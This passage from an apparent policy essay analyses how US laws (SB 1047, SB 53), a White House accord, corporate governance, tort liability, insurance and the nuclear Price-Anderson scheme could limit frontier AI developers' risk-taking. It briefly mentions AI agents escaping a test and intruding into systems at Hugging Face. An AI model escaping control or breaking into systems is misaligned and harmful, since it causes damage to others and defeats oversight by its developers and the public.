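SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, would have imposed a duty that didn't depend on the developer's own promises. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive modifications of them.

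Before training such a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent that. The bill would have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It defined critical harms as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, similar harm from a model acting with little human oversight, and other harms of comparable severity.

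A duty of reasonable care usually weighs the cost of a precaution against all the harm it would prevent, including harm to strangers. Under SB 1047, a court could therefore have found that the developer in the earlier example acted unreasonably by refusing the $3 billion safeguard, even though the safeguard would have saved the developer itself only $2 billion. Under SB 53, the refusal is lawful unless the developer's own framework promises the safeguard.

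Under the bill, courts would have considered how well a developer's safety protocol compared with those of similar companies. If every developer had cut its precautions in a race, weak protocols would have looked normal. But the comparison was only one of the factors courts would have weighed.

Supporters, who included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued that companies had already promised such testing and should not object to a law requiring it. Anthropic criticized an earlier draft but wrote that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. The amendments removed a proposed new state agency and limited penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

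The opponents had several objections:

- OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because many of the dangers concern national security and state laws could conflict.
- Meta and many open-source developers objected that a company that publishes its model can't control what others do with it, and might stop publishing models to avoid liability.
- Other critics said that nobody could know in advance what a court would consider an unreasonable risk from a new technology.

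The objection about open models is the strongest. A developer that publishes a model cannot monitor accounts or withdraw the model afterward, as it could if it sold access through its own servers. The bill's supporters could reply that this is a reason to take more care before publishing, since the public faces the same danger whatever the business model. The objection about uncertainty also has merit, but courts apply the same standard to doctors and engineers who use new methods.

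In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Newsom also objected to the scope of SB 1047. He wrote that the bill covered models by their size and cost, so it would miss smaller, specialized models that could be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and applies its main duties only to companies with high revenue. His objection therefore applies to SB 53 as well, but SB 53 costs developers much less, so mistakes in its scope do less damage.

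### The White House accord and proposals in Congress

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement...* (September 2026), but nobody can enforce it in court.

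The accord goes beyond SB 53 by including an outside auditor, and its signatories include companies that have resisted other rules. Like the state laws, it lets each company decide how much risk is tolerable. It could gain some legal effect indirectly, because SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to have the promised controls might therefore break California law.

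Congress has considered both strengthening developers' duties and reducing them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing program, which would give the department evidence about a system before its release. A developer that deployed such a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill doesn't set a level of risk at which a model would fail.

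Other proposals would stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a legislative proposal to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have passed a general override by December 2026.

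In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). A national law could close the gaps between states, but it could also lower the standard. If Congress copied SB 53 and overrode state laws, Illinois would lose its independent audits. Without an override, Illinois would keep them, because it accepts federal rules in place of its own only if they include equivalent audits.

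### What directors owe to outsiders

Company law could in principle govern how much risk a company takes, because directors make that decision. In Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, directors of an ordinary corporation owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders, but not to people whom its products might harm. Courts rarely overrule a business decision that informed directors made in good faith, so a board may spend money on public safety if it can connect the spending to the company's long-term interest. A board could easily make that connection for a $1 million safeguard, but would find it much harder for one that would cost shareholders $18 billion more than it saved them.

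Directors must also make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's main legal and safety risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety. Shareholders could bring a similar suit after an AI disaster. State laws now strengthen such a case, because directors who knowingly let a developer ignore its published framework are letting it break the law. But the directors' duty is to protect the company from the consequences of harming people. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company rather than to the victims.

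A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. Delaware's statute requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and that purpose. Directors may therefore openly choose the $18 billion sacrifice, but they don't have to. Under Section 365, the balancing requirement creates no duty to outsiders, and an informed, disinterested decision satisfies the directors' duties unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that weighed a 5% chance of catastrophe against a cure for cancer might well pass that test.

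Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares. In a private company worth $200 billion, that is a $4 billion stake. Once a company lists its shares on a stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough, so many more investors could sue.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to choose a majority of the board, which gives the trust's members, who hold no financial stake in the company, influence over who accepts the risk. However, Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, so the protection is strongest while investors support it.

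OpenAI is bound more tightly on paper. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change, subject to conditions. On safety and security, the directors may not weigh shareholders' financial interests and must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. A safety committee of the nonprofit can order safeguards and halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

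Of all US arrangements, this one comes closest to removing the developer's profit from the decision. If the directors followed it exactly, the $10 billion gain in the example would no longer count as a reason to release. They would still have to judge how much risk humanity should accept for the benefits, without a figure from any public body. The two boards had mostly the same members when the new structure began, so the committee's independence depends heavily on its few outside members. If they failed, the two attorneys general could act, but people the model might harm could not sue to enforce the conditions.

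## Would liability and insurance make developers bear the risk?

People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. Liability could lower a developer's risk tolerance without a regulator setting a numerical limit, because a developer that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it. In the earlier worked example, having to pay for the full $5 trillion in harm would lower the highest probability of catastrophe the developer accepts from 5% to 0.2%. No developer has $5 trillion, so reformers have looked for ways to collect the missing money from someone else, or to collect it before the disaster.

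### A model of testing, approval and liability

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, compare liability with government approval in a mathematical model with one developer and *N* households. The developer first chooses how novel to make its AI system. A more novel system is more useful, but its possible harm to the public is more uncertain. Nobody knows the harm in advance, though the developer and the public agree on the probabilities. The developer can then sell the system to everyone at once or to a small test group first. Either choice reveals the harm, after which the developer decides whether to keep selling.

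Let *u* be what the system is worth to each of *N* users, and *h* the harm that each user's activity does to every person. The developer charges users the full *u* but bears only its own share of the harm, as one member of the public, so it sells if *h* is below *u*. A social planner, who counts everyone's gains and losses, would sell only if *h* is below *u*/(*N* + 1). Suppose the system is worth $100 to each of a million households. The developer sells as long as each user's activity does less than $100 of harm to every person. The planner's limit is about a hundredth of a cent, because a million people bear that harm. The developer also skips the test in many cases where the planner would insist on it.

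| Policy | What the developer does in the 2023 model |
|---|---|
| A regulator controls testing and release, without liability | Builds a system that is too risky |
| The developer pays for all harm | Makes the planner's choice at every step |
| The developer pays for harm up to its revenue | Builds too risky a system and tests too little, but withdraws it once the harm is known |
| The regulator requires a test, and the developer pays for harm up to its revenue | Makes the planner's choice whenever a test is worthwhile |

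Approval alone is not enough because the regulator sees the system only after the developer has chosen its design. The developer still pays nothing for the harm that approved systems cause, so it gains more than the public does from making a design more novel, and it chooses designs that are too novel.

Full liability would make developers bear the risk without any regulator, but limited liability caps what a company can lose. Suppose a system would earn $10 billion, has a 10% chance of causing $200 billion in harm, and is otherwise harmless. The expected harm is $20 billion, so a social planner would not release it untested. A developer that can lose only its $10 billion in revenue expects to pay $1 billion, so it releases the system. If the regulator requires a test first, the developer learns whether the system is harmful. Selling a harmful system would then cost the developer all its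 revenue, so it would have nothing to gain. Once the harm is known, a capped payment can therefore be enough to deter release, even if it covers only a twentieth of the damage.

This combination has a small drawback, which is that some harmless systems go through an unnecessary test. Its larger weakness is that it assumes a test reveals the harm completely. Guerreiro and colleagues drop that assumption in their September 2024 revision, and the cap again distorts the decision to release. If the system in the example passed its test but still had a 6% chance of causing the $200 billion in harm, the expected harm would be $12 billion. The developer would expect to pay only $600 million and would release it. Tests for catastrophic risk leave this kind of doubt, because a model that behaves well for a few thousand testers may still help a user who wants a pathogen.

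The 2024 revision also tests a stricter threat, in which the regulator announces that it will reject any system whose novelty differs from the social optimum. The threat would work if developers believed it. But once a developer has built a system that is somewhat too novel but still worth having, the regulator does better by approving it. Developers know this in advance, so they have no reason to believe the threat.

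### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

The latest version of the paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), which is not yet peer reviewed, focuses on the case where developers are more optimistic than the public and the regulator cannot observe their true beliefs. Even unlimited liability then fails, because the developer in the worked example would apply its 0.2% limit to its own estimate of the probability of catastrophe. If its estimate were 0.1%, it would go ahead even if the regulator's were 1%.

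The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. To fully correct developers' choices, the tax would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, so every developer would pretend to be pessimistic to lower its tax.

Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the best policy has two stages:

1. The regulator allows immediate release if the harm it expects per user to each person is no more than (*u* − *i*)/(*N* + *χ*). Here *i* is the expected harm to the user, and *χ* is 1 if the developer suffers the public harm like everyone else and 0 if it does not. Otherwise, the regulator limits the release to a test group.
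2. The regulator updates its estimate with the test results and applies the same rule again. It then allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because the developer's beliefs no longer decide the outcome. The size of the test group balances what a larger test would teach against the harm it might do:

test group = *κ* × (*αΛN*/*κ*)^(1/(1−*α*)), up to a maximum of *κ*.

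*κ* is the number of testers needed to make the test certain to produce useful information, and *α*, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly small groups produce it. *Λ* is the expected future gain from learning divided by the expected net harm of adding one more tester. Suppose *N* is 100 million, *κ* is 1 million, *α* is 0.5 and *Λ* is 0.01. The regulator then allows 250,000 testers, who have a 50% chance of producing useful information. If the net harm per tester doubled, the regulator would allow only 62,500, who would have a 25% chance.

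The formula suits harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud or political polarization, but not rare misuse. If one person among the 100 million would use the model to build a weapon, there is only a 0.25% chance that he is among the 250,000 testers, and if he is, the catastrophe could happen during the test.

Approval works better in the 2026 version than in the 2023 version partly because the developer already has a finished system, so it can't respond to the approval rule by building something riskier. The conclusion also depends on judging every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the optimistic developer is right, the same policy needlessly holds back a useful product. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability performs well where developers know much more than regulators, largely agree with them, and face courts that can enforce damages. When those conditions fail,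 they favor approval, which means a public body again sets the limit on risk.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's own loss, when a small accident shows that a developer was risking a much larger, uninsurable disaster. Uninsurable disasters include those too large for any company to pay for and those so severe that no court would be left to hear the case. Developers would therefore pay for the risk beforehand, because nobody could pay for the disaster afterward. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would remove that requirement.

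Suppose that an AI agent escapes from a test and does $10 million in damage before its developer stops it. Experts testify that one such escape in 10,000 would end in a $5 trillion catastrophe, of which the developer could pay $200 billion. A 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving the other $4.8 trillion unpaid has an expected cost of $480 million. If a court added that sum to the $10 million, the developer would face roughly the full expected cost of every escape, and it would have to pay while it still had the money.

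The calculation depends on a probability that experts could easily disagree about by a factor of a thousand. At 1 in 10 million, the extra award would be only $480,000. The US Constitution also limits punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and the award in the example is 48 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly everyone at risk from a catastrophe would be outside it.

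Weil's method also depends on near misses happening and coming to light. A developer that could owe $480 million for a minor escape has more reason to conceal it, so the method would need strong reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers. It would do nothing about a disaster that had no smaller precursor. Even so, it is one of the few liability proposals that could affect how a developer handles extinction risk, because it doesn't require anyone to sue after an extinction.

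### Making rivals pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all of the damage, the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest. The idea comes from American state associations that use money from other insurers to pay policyholders when an insurer fails. A formula would set each developer's share according to how risky it is, and could use its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

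Friedman, then a law student, expects that victims would receive more money and that developers would watch each other. Developers might share safety techniques that they now have little reason to give away, agree on common precautions, or form a mutual insurer that charged careless members more. He suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law so that companies need not fear prosecution for cooperating on safety.

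The scheme changes a developer's interest in its rivals' conduct more than in its own. If ten developers are each worth $200 billion and one of them causes $5 trillion in harm, all ten lose everything, and the victims receive $2 trillion instead of $200 billion. The developer at fault loses no more than it would have lost alone, so its limit stays at 5%. But a safeguard that cut its risk by one percentage point would now save each of the ten an expected $2 billion. Together they would pay up to $20 billion for it, ten times what the developer would pay by itself, although the safeguard would be worth $50 billion to the public.

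The improvement therefore depends on whether the companies can reach and enforce agreements. Each would prefer the others to pay for the safeguard, and none can easily inspect a rival's laboratory without seeing its trade secrets.

Spreading the cost could also encourage carelessness, because a developer might rely on its rivals to pay. Friedman's main answer is to make the developer at fault spend everything it has before its rivals pay. He concedes that bankrupting it might be unwise if it was close to an important safety discovery or if a less careful company would buy its assets. In those cases, the law could start sharing the cost earlier and treat the rivals' money as a loan. He also argues that fear of a careless rival would give other developers more reason to restrain it.

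Joint liability could entrench the largest companies. A start-up worth $1 billion might struggle to find investors if a competitor's accident could wipe it out. Large companies would have a good safety reason and a commercial reason to keep newcomers out, and perhaps legal permission to coordinate. Setting liability shares by risk would help small companies, and a regulator could approve companies' agreements to keep safety rules from becoming barriers to entry.

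### What insurers could and could not discipline

Insurers can influence the companies they cover by inspecting them, charging more for dangerous practices, or refusing cover. But insurance also makes companies less careful, because the insurer pays for part of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether insurers would on balance improve the conduct of frontier developers. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, although he says it didn't fund the research.

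He finds considerable potential for improvement in catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the developer's customers, because several distortions weaken developers' caution there:

- Safety research costs a lot at the start, and rivals can use the results for free.
- Companies race for market share, so they put too much of their research budget into capabilities.
- An AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island would damage the reputation of the whole industry, but each company considers only its own share of that damage.
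- Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, and people underestimate disasters they have never seen.

Trout finds little evidence that the judgment-proof problem is important for the major developers, but he considers only losses that commercial insurers could cover. He puts the upper limit of that cover at about $20 billion for one company, which a developer worth $200 billion could pay itself. The critics are concerned with harm above $200 billion, which the developer could not pay and no commercial insurer would cover.

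An insurer with $20 billion at stake would therefore have limited influence over the worst risks. In the worked example, cover at a flat price would reduce the developer's possible loss to $180 billion and raise its risk limit from 5% to about 5.6%. If the premium reflected the risk exactly, the limit would return to 5%. A safeguard that cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would save the insurer only $200 million in expected claims but would be worth $50 billion to the public.

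Insurers could still help counteract a developer's overconfidence. Suppose the developer thinks its yearly risk is close to zero, while the insurer estimates 3% and would charge $600 million for the $20 billion cover. If a safeguard would reduce the insurer's estimate to 1%, the premium would fall by $400 million. The developer would buy the safeguard for $300 million even if it thought there was no danger. Trout also expects measures against insurable disasters to reduce the chance of uninsurable ones, to the extent that the two kinds have the same causes.

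Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. They also sometimes charge too little to win business, and an underwriter who sells an underpriced policy may have left before the claim arrives. Trout therefore opposes a broad mandate that lets companies choose any policy. He would require cover for a narrow set of catastrophes, preferably from one specialized mutual insurer that the major developers would own together. A single insurer could afford experts and would not have to undercut rivals. He would bar companies from relying on "pure captives", insurers that a company owns to insure itself, because they add no independent judgment. For disasters beyond commercial cover, he has suggested that the government charge developers premiums based on risk. In the case of extinction, the premiums would work as a tax on dangerous activity, since nobody could collect on the policy.

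### The nuclear precedent

The United States already has a three-layer scheme for nuclear power that combines compulsory insurance with shared liability, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congress extended the act in 2024 through the end of 2065.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The operator's insurers | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective premiums | All operators in the pool, after an accident anywhere | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion in total |
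| Beyond the first two layers | Whoever Congress decides should pay | No fixed amount |

The primary insurance limit has applied since January 2024. Nuclear operators would pay the retrospective premiums in installments of at most about $25 million per reactor a year, and might also owe a 5% surcharge for legal costs. The insurance covers anyone who is legally liable for the accident, including suppliers, so victims can be paid without first working out which contractor was at fault. In a serious enough accident, operators also give up several legal defenses.

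Price-Anderson shows that insurers can cover a new technology before they have loss data. In 1957 they pooled their capacity to offer $60 million per reactor, and the government promised up to another $500 million. After the Three Mile Island accident, the insurers paid about $70 million for evacuation costs and, later, lawsuits. No accident under the scheme has been large enough to require the second layer.

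Nuclear operators also began to inspect each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded in 1979 and which has evaluated their plants ever since. This resembles the monitoring Friedman hopes for, but shared liability was probably not the main reason they did it. The retrospective premium was then only $5 million per reactor, a small threat compared with the public anger and new regulation that another accident would have brought.

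Copying the nuclear scheme in full would be dangerous because it also caps what operators owe. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident, including cleanup and decommissioning, at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. A similar accident in the United States would cost far more than both layers cover. In the worked example, capping liability at $16 billion would raise the probability of catastrophe the developer would accept from 5% to more than 60%. Licensing and detailed safety rules prevent nuclear operators from taking more risk in response to such a cap. Frontier developers in the United States need no license, so a cap without a licensing requirement would remove their strongest financial restraint.

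### Can victims prove who caused the harm?

All these schemes depend on a court finding some developer responsible. Friedman notes that if courts rarely do so, the threat of shared liability is weak.

Logs can connect a developer's own agents to an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, but misuse by an outsider is much harder to prove. If a terrorist kills thousands of people with a pathogen, plaintiffs must show that he used a particular model, that he would have failed without it, and that his crime does not relieve the developer of responsibility. American courts are more willing to hold a company liable for someone else's crime if the crime was foreseeable, and a developer that publishes a framework about biological weapons would struggle to argue that such an attack was not. But it would still be hard to prove that the terrorist would have failed without the model, because no one can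 observe what he would have done without it. Strict liability doesn't remove this problem, since plaintiffs must still prove causation.

The European Union has eased the burden of proof. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume that a product was defective, that the defect caused the harm, or both, provided the victim shows that whatever is presumed is likely. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for damage to property used solely for business. The directive could therefore help a person injured by an AI-controlled machine, but not a company in Hugging Face's position.

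### Would heavy liability cost the public useful AI?

Full liability led to the right decision in the model of Guerreiro and colleagues because the developer charged users everything the system was worth. Real developers capture only part of the value, so in the worked example a fully liable developer would accept at most a 0.2% probability of catastrophe, although a limit of 0.6% would be best for everyone together. At a probability of 0.4%, that developer would withhold a model that would leave everyone together $10 billion better off.

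This is a problem for ordinary products and for companies rich enough to pay for the harm they cause. It matters less for catastrophes, where delaying to improve safeguards often preserves most of the benefit. Lawmakers could limit the problem by reserving the strictest rules for catastrophic harm, as Trout proposes, and leaving wrong answers and copied text to ordinary law. They could also reward developers for public benefits, though a medical discovery is at least as hard to price as a disaster.

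### What insurers and courts did in 2026

Insurers mostly moved away from AI risk. According to Trout, brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the small AI losses seen by late 2025, even though few mentioned AI. Courts tend to read unclear policies in the customer's favor, which gave insurers a reason to write clearer ones. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

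Catastrophes were largely uninsured before that. Trout says that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and that they cap the payment for any single claim. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is only 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout thinks is the most cover one company could buy.

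Courts have gone further in considering developers' liability for harm to individual users than for harm to the public. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, after her son's suicide. She and the company agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could establish what a chatbot developer owes its users.

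As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on who must pay for that year's agent incidents, and no insurer appears to have announced a payment for one. A company that sued over an intrusion by a developer's agents would face some unsettled law. Many American states don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the main federal hacking statute requires intentional access, which is hard to apply when the developer did not tell its agents to break in. The developer could also settle privately for the cost of the cleanup, which would compensate the victim but include nothing for the risk of a catastrophe from the same failure.
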